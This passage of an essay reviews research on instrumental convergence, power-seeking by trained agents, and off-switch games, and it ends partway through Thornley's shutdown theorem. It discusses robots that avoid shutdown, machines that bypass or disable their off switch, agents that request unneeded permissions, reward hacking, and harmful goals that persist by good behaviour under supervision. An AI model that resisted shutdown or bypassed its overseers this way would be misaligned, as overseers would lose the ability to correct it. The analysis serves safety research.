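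Gallow replied that power-seeking plans may be more numerous, which would favour them, but may also leave more to chance, which would count against them. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example. The commenter then removed both biases by making every result predictable and keeping the number of actions the same. If the values of different worlds were independent, there would then be no reason to favour technology. But if similar worlds are valued similarly, there is a reason, because larger changes reach worlds that differ more. The objection seems right, and it shows that even-odds results for pairs of plans can't settle whether agents will tend to seek resources.

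### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney compares positions in a decision tree, which branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. The tree has a finite number of final outcomes, at least three, and the agent gives each a utility between 0 and 1. At each position, the agent can choose from a set of lotteries, each of which gives every outcome a probability. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

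Tarsney's random draw of utilities has to meet three conditions, which differ from Gallow's. First, swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change the probability of the overall assignment. Second, the draw rules out no range of utilities in advance. Third, the agent has zero probability of being indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney doesn't require the utilities to be independent, or high and low values to be equally common.

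He then defines three grades of convergence for a choice between two positions. Under weak convergence, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more power as the one with less. Under strict convergence, it is more likely to choose the one with more power. Under absolute convergence, it does so with probability 1. Each must hold for every random draw that meets his conditions.

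The simplest way to have more power in one position than in another is to be able to do everything you could do in the other position and something else besides. Tarsney calls this inclusion. Suppose one café serves tea and coffee, and another serves tea, coffee and cocoa. An agent whose favourite is cocoa goes to the second café. An agent with a different favourite is indifferent and tosses a coin. If each drink is equally likely to be the agent's one favourite, it chooses the second café two-thirds of the time. Tarsney's first proposition is that inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

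His second proposition covers cases where one position is better than another whichever outcome the agent prefers. For example, one position might let the agent give any drink it picks a 50 per cent chance, with 25 per cent for each of the other two. A stronger position raises the chosen drink to 80 per cent and cuts the others to 10 per cent each. The agent does better in the stronger position whichever drink it likes most, so convergence is absolute.

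The agent would also accept some risk to reach the stronger position. If it values the weaker position at 0.5, the stronger one at 0.7, and failure at 0, it will try for the stronger position as long as the chance of failure is below about 29 per cent.

Tarsney uses these results to defend parts of Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died, so survival tends to give it at least as many options. An agent that gives up nothing to get information can ignore it and act as it would have done anyway. Money or computing power may help with almost any aim. These arguments assume that the agent gives up nothing to survive or to gain information or resources, and Tarsney accepts that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others.

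He also compares positions that lead to different outcomes. As in Turner and colleagues' theorems, one position counts as more powerful if its options include a relabelled copy of the other's. The third proposition is that greater power in this sense gives only weak convergence. Suppose going up gives a 1/2 chance of tea, 1/3 of coffee and 1/6 of cocoa. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with a 1/3 chance of tea, 1/2 of coffee and 1/6 of cocoa, and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping tea and coffee turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down gives more power. But both lower lotteries give a smaller chance of tea than the upper one, a larger chance of coffee and the same chance of cocoa. The agent goes down if it prefers coffee to tea and up if it prefers tea, so it is equally likely to go either way.

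According to the fourth proposition, strict convergence holds again if the relabelled copy lies entirely in the interior of the larger set. Convergence still isn't absolute, because an agent may prefer the position with less power if it offers the outcome the agent most wants.

### Why no single ranking predicts choice

All four definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that a better definition can't fix this, because any complete ranking of positions by power will fail to predict some choices unless we make stronger assumptions about the agent's goals than his three conditions.

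Suppose an agent faces three outcomes. In one position it can remove an outcome of its choice, which leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In another position it can boost one outcome to a probability of 3/5, which leaves the other two with 1/5 each.

An agent that is easy to please might value two of the outcomes at 1 and the third at 0. It prefers removing the bad outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1, to boosting a good one, which gives it 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0. It prefers boosting the good outcome, which gives it 3/5, to removing a bad one, which gives it 1/2.

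In general, let the best outcome be worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one *x*. Removal is worth (1 + *x*)/2 and boosting is worth (3 + *x*)/5, so removal is better when *x* is greater than 1/3. If the utilities are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, removal is better two-thirds of the time. But Tarsney's conditions also allow distributions in which *x* is below 1/3 for nearly every agent, so nearly all of them choose boosting. Whichever position a ranking puts higher, some permitted distribution makes agents more likely to choose the other. Ranking the two equally also fails, because agents would then have to be equally likely to choose either one under every permitted distribution.

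Tarsney considers one natural measure of power, which is the highest probability the agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all such sets. In this example it is about 0.69 for removal and 0.65 for boosting, so it makes the wrong prediction about hard-to-please agents. Turner's POWER gives a complete ranking, but only after someone chooses a distribution over reward functions.

### Near-absolute power

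Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose its favourite outcome, so no position can have higher expected utility. Easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents therefore agree that no position is better.

It almost disappears for near-absolute power too. Suppose a position lets the agent give any outcome a probability of 98 per cent, with 1 per cent for each of the others. The position is worth 0.98 + 0.01*x*, which is always more than boosting. Removal is better only if *x* is above about 0.98, and then by at most 0.01. An agent that is hard to please gets 0.98 from the position, compared with 0.5 from removal.

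Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world with many rivals, where seeking power is very risky and may rule out things like a quiet life. Most expected-utility maximisers would find near-absolute power tempting unless their prospects without it were already very good or they had to give up a great deal to seek it. The argument shows how much such power would be worth to an agent, but not how likely the agent is to get it.

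It also doesn't establish the disempowerment claim by itself. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any suggestion. Each has absolute power over the toppings, and nobody has lost power. He thinks it plausible that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves it to others to show this formally.

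### Having resources and pursuing them

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, by Sharadin, centers on the gap between the value of power and the value of pursuing it. Bostrom's argument needs the premise that acting to acquire extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal, and Sharadin asks what "promote" means. A natural answer is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline would. Doing nothing can't be the baseline in every case. If a job applicant will be hired only by doing nothing, then doing nothing promotes the goal of being hired, even though it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would.

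Sharadin therefore thinks an act promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Acquiring extreme resources would promote almost any goal if the alternative were acquiring none, but agents will seldom face that choice. It would be dangerous for agents to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones, but doing so doesn't promote every goal. For example, a million dollars is no better than one dollar for buying a stick of gum.

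Bostrom's example of recounting paperclips suggests a reply. An agent that wants to be as certain as possible of getting its gum could use the extra money to guard against unlikely problems, such as the shop being closed. But the gain would be tiny, so even a small drawback to getting the money would outweigh it. Extra resources are more useful for a goal with no natural limit, such as calculating digits of pi. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. Pursuing extreme amounts of resources is also harder than pursuing moderate amounts and can fail in worse ways, so it may not be the better plan even for an agent that would benefit from succeeding.

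Sharadin also considers the view that an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. On this view, counting another grain of sand promotes the goal of counting them all, but buying a warehouse does not. This view is less useful for predicting behaviour, because an expected-utility maximiser will buy the warehouse if that makes a complete count sufficiently more likely.

Tarsney's theorems already compare one position with another, so the demand for a comparison is no objection to them. But it does limit how we can use them. An agent choosing between moderate and extreme resources may have to give something up to get the larger amount, and the positions it is comparing then include that loss.

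### Why the verdicts differ

Gallow calls the instrumental convergence thesis mostly false, while Tarsney finds an important truth in it. They differ partly over which outcomes an agent may care about. Suppose a robot can either accept shutdown or stay on without any penalty, and if it stays on it can shelve books, water plants, sweep the floor or do nothing. Each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. If being off and being on but idle count as the same outcome, there are four outcomes. Three-quarters of the time the robot's favourite is one of the three active ones, and otherwise it tosses a coin between staying on and shutting down, so it stays on 87.5 per cent of the time. If the robot can care about the difference between being idle and being off, as Gallow would allow, there are five outcomes and it stays on 80 per cent of the time, which is lower but still a strong bias towards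 staying on.

The definition of power makes a bigger difference. Tarsney compares positions in which one agent can do more than another, so the extra options are built into the comparison. Gallow asks whether random preferences favour survival or resources in whatever decision the agent faces, and in some decisions they don't. For example, if the robot could do only one thing after staying on, its chance of staying on would fall to 50 per cent. The two results are compatible. Gallow accepts a bias towards acts that allow more choices, and Tarsney accepts that an agent may have to give up some options to gain others.

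Gallow and Tarsney also treat independence differently, though neither fully answers the objection about similar worlds. Tarsney lets the utilities of different outcomes depend on each other, so he can include a population of agents that each like only one outcome. But he also requires that swapping outcomes leave the probabilities unchanged, so he can't make two greys more alike in value than grey and red. Representing that similarity requires specifying which outcomes the agent sees as similar.

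A commenter on Gallow's draft thought that any distribution of goals chosen from first principles would be arbitrary, unlike the one our training methods actually produce. Gallow had asked another critic which distribution to use instead, explaining that he had chosen the most natural one he could think of to be charitable to Bostrom's thesis. His choice is fair for testing an argument that is supposed to hold whatever an agent wants, but it doesn't predict how trained systems will behave.

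## Does training produce agents the theorems describe?

Developers train an AI system by running it on many tasks and adjusting it after each batch to do better on the next. Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies and left extending them to learned policies for future work. Gallow and Tarsney also assume an agent that maximises expected utility and has a randomly drawn goal. Training may not produce agents that fit either assumption.

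### Does exploitation make agents consistent?

The usual argument that capable agents will maximise expected utility relies on losses like those of Omohundro's traveller, who uses up resources going round the same three cities. Philosophers call such a cycle a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers a red token to a blue one, blue to green, and green to red, and will pay 1 dollar for any swap it likes. It starts with the green token and 10 dollars. After paying to swap for blue, then red, then green, it has the green token again but only 7 dollars. If developers reward the agent for the money it has left, training will weaken its habit of trading in a circle, because attempts that do so score worse. People who accept the argument expect training to remove other inconsistencies in the same way, until the agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser.

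But training penalises only the losses that occur during training, and an agent can avoid those without acquiring consistent preferences. The token trader could learn never to buy back a token it has sold. It would then stop at red with 8 dollars, although it still prefers green to red.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a similar point about agents whose preferences have gaps. Suppose an agent prefers a trip to Rome with a 10-dollar voucher to the same trip without one, but has no preference between either of these and a trip to Lisbon. An expected-utility maximiser can't have these preferences, because if it valued Lisbon and plain Rome equally, it would prefer Rome with the voucher to Lisbon. The agent with the gap might swap Rome and the voucher for Lisbon, then swap Lisbon for plain Rome, losing the voucher for nothing. Thornley argues that it can protect itself by never choosing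 an option worse than one it has already turned down. It then refuses the second swap and keeps the gap in its preferences. Adam Bales, in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), also concludes that the argument from exploitation to expected-utility maximisation fails.

Even if the argument worked, we could conclude little from it about whether agents seek power. An agent that always accepts shutdown maximises a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which it accepts and 0 to the rest, and consistency alone doesn't rule out that function.

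The worry about shutdown doesn't depend on expected utility either. Thornley's theorem, as Thorstad sets it out, concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that someone presses it, or press it itself. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences don't go in a circle, that it plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it doesn't mind interfering with the button as such. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press.

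The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between the two, and Thornley, Carissa Cullen and colleagues have tried to train such agents, which are meant to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Thorstad illustrates this with a small grid where an agent collects coins and can press a button that extends the game from two steps to five. An ordinary trained agent will often press the button to get more coins. The agents in Cullen's project learn to choose between the short and long games at random, and to collect as many coins as they can in either one. In simple grids they came close to the best possible score on both measures.

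Training can therefore produce a competent agent that doesn't try to prolong its own operation, at least in a grid environment. Thorstad objects that this lowers performance, since the agent chooses at random between the shorter and longer games no matter how many coins the longer one offers. This also affects the forecast of power-seeking, because a developer who rewarded the total number of coins would be training the agent to prefer the longer game.

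### What reward does to an agent

Turner himself came to think that people, including those working on power-seeking, had misunderstood the role of reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward is a signal the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever processing led to the rewarded action. An agent trained this way need not want reward, or even have a concept of it.

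Suppose a robot gets a reward for each book it shelves. By the end of training it might want shelved books, tidy rooms or the librarian's approval, or it might have only habits, such as reading a label and walking to the matching shelf. Any of these could have earned the same reward. *Physics of RL*, an essay on how reinforcement learning shapes a system's reasoning, describes an extreme case in which the system memorises a table of good actions for every training environment.

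This makes a theorem about reward functions weaker evidence of how trained systems will behave, since a robot that runs on habits might not react when someone tries to switch it off. But Turner's argument doesn't show that trained systems lack goals. Memorised actions don't help in situations that training never covered, so a system that handles new problems well over several days probably has something that works like a goal. We would still need to find out which goal it has learned.

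### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that a trained agent has learned some reward function, though not necessarily the one its developers used. They consider every reward function that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal, and call these the "training-compatible goal set".

One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end both fit that training perfectly. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

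To see how this applies to shutdown, suppose developers move the shelving robot to a building it has never seen and can't leave. At the entrance it can switch itself off or go into one of three rooms and stay there. The robot never visited any of these four states in training, so Krakovna and Kramar treat the rewards for those states as unconstrained.

In Krakovna and Kramar's model, shutdown gives its reward once, but a room gives its reward at every step the robot spends there. With a discount rate of 0.9, an endless series of equal rewards is worth ten times a single one. Suppose the robot's goal assigns a reward of 10 to shutdown and 0.5 to each room. Staying in a room forever is then worth 5, so the robot switches itself off. If we swap the rewards for shutdown and one of the rooms, staying in that room is worth 100 and shutdown is worth 0.5, so the robot goes in. By their reasoning,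 the swapped goal fits the training just as well as the original.

This kind of swap is possible with each of the three rooms, so by Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, at least 75 per cent of the compatible goals lead the robot to avoid shutdown. With *n* suitable states, the fraction is at least *n*/(*n* + 1). A state counts even if the robot doesn't stay in it, as long as the robot can keep returning to it.

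The number of suitable states depends on the agent's patience, because the agent's visits to a state, each discounted for delay, must add up to more than one. Suppose the robot reaches a room on its third step and never leaves. At a discount rate of 0.5, its visits add up to only 0.5, so the result doesn't cover that room. At 0.9, they add up to 8.1. As the discount rate approaches 1, every state the agent can reach and keep returning to becomes suitable.

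The bound of 75 per cent doesn't show how much the robot's choice depends on how the model rewards shutdown. Suppose each of the three rooms is one step away, the discount rate is 0.9, and all four rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The robot chooses shutdown only once in 4,000 cases. If the rewards are instead drawn between −1 and 0, it chooses shutdown about 86 per cent of the time. This is because the robot receives nothing after shutdown, which is the worst it can do when all rewards are positive and the best it can do when all are negative. Krakovna and Kramar assume non-negative rewards as a simplification, which excludes a robot that is penalised for every further step.

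They also assume that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training. The argument seems to require, too, that the agent couldn't have reached the new situation from those states. If the robot could have walked from the old library to the new building, a goal that gave 100 to one of the new rooms would have been a reason to stop shelving books and leave. The swap could then produce a goal that doesn't fit the robot's behaviour in training.

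### The albino snake

The *n*/(*n* + 1) result counts goals. To infer from this count what a trained agent will probably do, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the compatible set.

Thorstad argues that current systems, contrary to the equal-likelihood assumption, learn to represent features such as theft and danger and respond to those features in new cases. In his example, you come across someone's unattended pet albino snake. You could steal it or walk away. You could also kill it or use it to frighten children, but these extra options hardly reduce the chance that you will walk away. You have never been in this situation, but you have learned from other situations that stealing is wrong. Under the equal-likelihood assumption, an artificial agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have learned nothing about albino snakes,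 and each extra option would make it less likely to walk away.

This is a convincing objection to treating all the goals as equally likely, but it doesn't establish what an agent will have learned about shutdown. In CoinRun, too, an agent applied what it had learned to a new situation, but it had learned to respond to the wrong feature. Thorstad acknowledges that current training may include little experience of shutdown requests. He expects an agent to be more likely to honour an urgent, well-justified request than a bare announcement in the middle of a task.

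A bias in training can make the robot more or less likely to avoid shutdown. Suppose it will end up with one of four goals, one that favours shutdown and three that each favour a different room. If the goals are equally likely, the robot avoids shutdown 75 per cent of the time. If training makes the shutdown goal twelve times as likely as each of the others, the figure falls to 20 per cent. If training makes that goal only a fifth as likely as each of the others, perhaps because developers rewarded only finished work, the figure rises to about 94 per cent.

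How the bias works matters as much as its size. If the shutdown goal is twelve times as likely as each rival goal and there are 99 rooms instead of three, the robot avoids shutdown 89 per cent of the time, because the rivals together are much more likely than the shutdown goal. But if training teaches the robot a general lesson, such as "stop when people want you to stop", and the lesson holds 80 per cent of the time, the number of rooms makes no difference. Thorstad's snake example is an argument for this second kind of bias.

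*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) makes a similar distinction in economic theory. It models a principal who can train an agent in only some of the states the agent will face. The agent follows its training in those states. It also revises its bias, the difference between its preferences and the principal's, and acts on the revised bias in all other states. Training can therefore improve behaviour in states it never covered, and the principal does best by over-correcting the agent in the trainable states. This benefit disappears if any bias is possible. Krakovna and Kramar's model resembles that case because it lets the agent's goal take any form outside training.

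Experiments suggest that what a model learns in training carries over to other situations, though not always in the way developers want. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a study in which researchers added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and training on health conversations alone improved its results on other subjects. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes two studies of bad training. In one, a model that learned to write insecure code began giving malicious advice about unrelated things. In the other, Anthropic researchers trained a model on badly flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. It cheated on graded tasks but behaved normally elsewhere, unless a prompt presented a harmful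 request as something a grader would score. None of these models seems to have goals drawn at random from all those that fit its training.

### Which traits spread

Recent theory tries to replace the random draw with a description of what training reinforces. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that changes in a trait during training follow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that one can read off a system's output, the equation is

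ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here *s* is how strongly an output shows the trait, *T* is the average of *s* over the system's outputs, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes an output's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs that show more of the trait tend to become more probable. A trait can therefore spread even if the reward doesn't explicitly include it, but only if some outputs already show it.

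Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from a user, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. With four options, a model that can't do the sum gets a quarter right by guessing and at least half right by following such hints, so deference increased its reward in training even though nobody had asked for it.

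Power-seeking could spread in the same way. Suppose a coding agent asks for permissions it doesn't need in 10 per cent of its attempts, and that these attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time while the others succeed 50 per cent of the time. If each round of training reproduces each kind of attempt in proportion to its successes, the share with unneeded requests rises to 11.8 per cent after one round and about 41 per cent after ten. If reviewers instead catch some of these requests and mark the attempts as failures, lowering their success rate to 40 per cent, the share falls to about 1 per cent after ten rounds. Whether power-seeking spreads therefore depends on whether it raises the agent's success rate in the environments developers build, after any penalties.

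The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how common a behaviour will become from its advantage in reward and also from its frequency before reinforcement learning. If a fraction π of attempts show the behaviour, its log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)), grow at a rate proportional to π(1 − π) times that advantage. For the same advantage, the log-odds therefore grow about 25 times more slowly when the behaviour appears in 1 per cent of attempts than when it appears in half.

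In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

A system that gets 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly among its training environments, illustrates why this might be so. With ten environments, it gets 1,000 attempts in each, which may be plenty for learning a trick that works only there. With 1,000 environments, it gets at most ten attempts to learn such a trick, but it can use all 10,000 to learn a strategy that works everywhere, provided that what it learns in one environment carries over to the others.

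*Physics of RL* presents a simple model of this process, which divides a system's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on local skills. Each approach improves with use, and training shifts the system towards whichever earns more reward. If reasoning about reward earns more on average, and carries over between environments at least as well as local skills do, it can start out rare and still become dominant once there are enough environments. The essay acknowledges that some of its assumptions are unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at one approach never helps with the other. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) also provides contrary evidence, as it did not find that reward-seeking increased during the training of the open model Olmo 3.

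According to the essay, much of its analysis would apply equally to instrumental power-seeking if such behavior is rewarded in a large enough part of training. Varied training could therefore make power-seeking more likely, since extra computing time or access helps with many kinds of task. But the prediction covers general strategies, many of which are harmless. One reader of the essay pointed out that arithmetic also works across environments. Checking one's work and asking for clarification do too, and respecting limits on access might as well, if developers enforce them everywhere.

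Penalties work only on behaviour that shows up in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a capable system with harmful goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would earn high reward, and training would reinforce the harmful goals that led it to behave well. If so, penalties would not remove those goals. But a system that behaves equally well because it cares about its users earns the same reward, so this argument explains how harmful goals could survive training but not why they would become more common than good ones.

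When two motives lead to the same reward, their relative frequency after training depends largely on how common each was before training. Redwood Research's "behavioral selection model" includes this effect, since the final likelihood of a pattern of thinking depends partly on how likely it was before selection began. For language models, that starting point comes from human writing and earlier stages of training, which developers can examine and change.

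## Shutdown as a game between a person and a machine

The models so far leave out why someone might switch the agent off. The coffee robot treats the switch as a hazard, much like a flat battery. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a machine that aims at whatever a particular person values but doesn't know exactly what that is. This machine has a reason to take the person's decision about the switch into account, because that decision is evidence about what the machine should be doing.

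The off-switch game concerns a single act, such as booking a hotel room, which is worth U to the person. The person knows U, while the machine knows only the probability of each possible value. The machine moves first and has three options. It can bypass the switch and act at once, for a payoff of U, or switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. It can also propose the act and wait for the person to either allow it, for a payoff of U, or switch the machine off, for a payoff of 0. Both players get the same payoff because the machine's only aim is to benefit the person.

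If the machine decides alone, the best it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0, where E[U] is the average value of the act. If it waits for a person who never makes mistakes, the act goes ahead only when U is positive. The machine's gain from deferring is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This can't be negative, because the person chooses the better option for the actual value of U, while the machine has to make one choice that covers every possible value. It is positive whenever the machine thinks the act could turn out either good or bad.

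Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring is worth 6, because the person stops the act in the bad cases. The gain of 4 is the expected harm that deferring avoids. This gain shrinks as the machine becomes more confident that U is positive. If the probability of +10 is 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9. If the machine is certain that U is +10, both are worth 10, and it has no reason to prefer deferring.

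The gain from waiting also depends on the person's decision being related to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the person with a bolt of lightning, which could also shut the machine down. If a random event would stop the act half the time regardless of its value, waiting would be worth 1 instead of 2, and the machine would do better to act. A machine that models people's decisions as random therefore has the same reason as the coffee robot to disable the switch.

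So the result applies to a much narrower set of machines than the theorems about random goals do. It covers machines that aim to benefit a person but are uncertain what would do so, and developers would have to find a way to build them.

### People who make mistakes

If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when e reaches 0.4. Above that, the machine acts without waiting. The machine's chance of being wrong if it acts is also 0.4. When a good act would help as much as a bad one would hurt, the machine defers only while the person is less likely to be wrong than the machine is.

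A machine that is sure the act is worth +10 gets 10(1 − e) from deferring, so it bypasses the switch if there is any chance that the person will stop it by mistake. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But the machine also bypasses the switch when its certainty is unjustified.

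People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To represent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a person who is more likely to allow an act the more it is worth, and who decides almost at random when U is close to zero. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an act worth U, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U. C is the event that the person overrules what the machine would have done alone. The term |μ| Pr(C) is what the machine would lose if the person overruled it at random. The other term is what the machine gains because the person doesn't overrule it at random. This gain is greater when the machine is less certain of U or when the person's decisions follow U more closely.

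Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) show in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the machine's choice depends on only five numbers, whatever form its beliefs and people's errors take: the probability that the act is good, its average benefit if good, its average harm if bad, and the person's chances of judging correctly when it is good and when it is bad. They treat a person who errs as a perfectly rational person whose utility has the opposite sign. So the machine doesn't know whether it is playing with a partner who shares its aim or against an opponent in a constant-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

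The formula shows that the machine's choice depends on which kind of mistake people make. In the example with U at +10 or −10, a lax supervisor might allow every good act but catch only 40 per cent of the bad ones. Deferring is then worth 6 − 2.4 = 3.6, more than the 2 from acting at once, so the machine defers. If a nervous supervisor stops every bad act but also three-quarters of the good ones, deferring is worth only 1.5, so the machine acts at once. This is the opposite of what safety requires, because the machine bypasses the supervisor who would have stopped all the harm.

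Designers can't fix this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the machine has more actions to choose from. They also assume that the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. With another source, a machine might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the learning more explicitly. The machine learns the person's utilities from their stated preferences, and the person may be unable to compare some options, perhaps because they have several goals.

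### A machine that is wrong about its goal

Programmers might also make a mistake in the machine's model of human preferences. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works out the consequences. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework for machines that pursue a person's goal while learning what it is.

In Carey's game, a risky act is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe act is always worth 1. The machine has the right model 90% of the time, but otherwise a sign error makes it count the −50 as +54. The faulty machine still learns from the person but draws the wrong conclusion. It values the risky act at 2 or more in every case, so no instruction can make it rate the safe act higher.

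The faulty machine does the harmful version of the act in 5 per cent of games, which reduces the person's payoff by an average of 2.5 per game. Since the person can never gain more than 2 from a game, they lose on average however they play. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it.

Carey gets a better result by hard-coding the machine to obey shutdown orders while it reasons about everything else. The person can order the safe act, then order a shutdown if the machine does something different. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine will take a route on which the button doesn't work if one is available. If the machine gets a large reward for shutting down, even a sound machine switches itself off. Carey also tries giving the machine a reward equal to what it expects to lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the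 button leaves the machine slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, such as reusing the button's parts.

The one-in-ten error rate is only an illustration, so the game doesn't estimate how often designers would make such mistakes. But it does show that the machine's uncertainty protects people only against errors that its model allows for. This is a serious limit because people want an off switch mainly for failures that nobody foresaw.

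### What each side can see

Even a machine with exactly the right goal may do best to bypass a perfectly rational person. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with a person who wants to delete some files and an assistant that has code for the job. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

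| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person can then infer that any request is about modern code, and refuses on version 1.0, where modern code would crash the computer.

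In this solution, the assistant bypasses the switch half the time, and the person is better off as a result. An observer who counted every such case as power-seeking would overstate the danger. But the observer might find it hard to tell this assistant from one with a harmful goal, because both act on something the person can't see, and neither asks first.

Garber and colleagues prove that if either the person or the assistant knows everything the other knows, that side can always make the decision alone, so an assistant with this advantage never needs to ask. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but it runs one type of code without asking if the person knows the whole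 number. Allowing the assistant to send one extra kind of message can also change it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

A machine that can tell the person everything relevant has no need to bypass them. If the assistant in the original example could report the type of code, the person would decide correctly in all four cases, the average payoff would be 2, and the assistant could always wait. Such reporting may be impractical when a system handles far more information than a person can read. The model also assumes that asking doesn't reduce the payoff. If asking reduced it by more than 4 in the game where U is +10 or −10, the machine would act at once even if the person were a perfect judge.

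### Listening without deferring

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives an example in which a small chance of error stops a machine from deferring to a person. An assistant called Rob thinks a hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking it without asking her is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfectly reliable answer is worth 40.5. Since the gain is only 0.5, Rob stops deferring once there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that the answer he hears doesn't match Alice's real preference, for example because she is lying or deceiving herself, or because he misheard her.

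If the chance is 2 per cent, Rob is still willing to hear Alice's answer but will book the room whatever she says. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by getting free information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to this principle. Neth points out that deferring is different, because an agent that defers gives up the option of ignoring the answer. Some agents would not even want the information, such as those that give extra weight to the worst case or aren't certain they will update their beliefs correctly.

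If Rob's beliefs about Alice are reasonable, so is booking the room. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly, since the machine would always defer. If Rob's deference depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get the beliefs right instead, which Neth thinks is probably just as hard. When the stakes are higher, a machine might be so confident in a plan to stop climate change that it carries out the plan without asking and turns the sky permanently orange.

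Neth concludes that we have no good reason to think failures to defer would be extremely rare, though this doesn't mean they would be common. Rob's threshold is low because Rob has little to gain by asking. Suppose a machine is 90 per cent sure that an act is worth +10. If the act would otherwise be worth −10, the machine stops deferring once the person's error rate passes 10 per cent. If it would otherwise be worth −80, the machine keeps deferring up to an error rate of about 47 per cent. A machine that estimates harm correctly would therefore defer more readily when a bad act would do more damage. A machine like Carey's, which is confident and wrong, is a worse danger.

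### Why an agent might press its own button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, doesn't assume that the agent aims at anyone's benefit. Suppose the agent expects someone to press its shutdown button with a probability of 50 per cent if it leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent the press and 90 per cent if it tries to cause it. These actions have no other effects. By Thornley's theorem, the agent will reliably try to bring about whichever it prefers, a pressed button or an unpressed one, if it meets six conditions:

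- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which other options it has.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step and plans accordingly.
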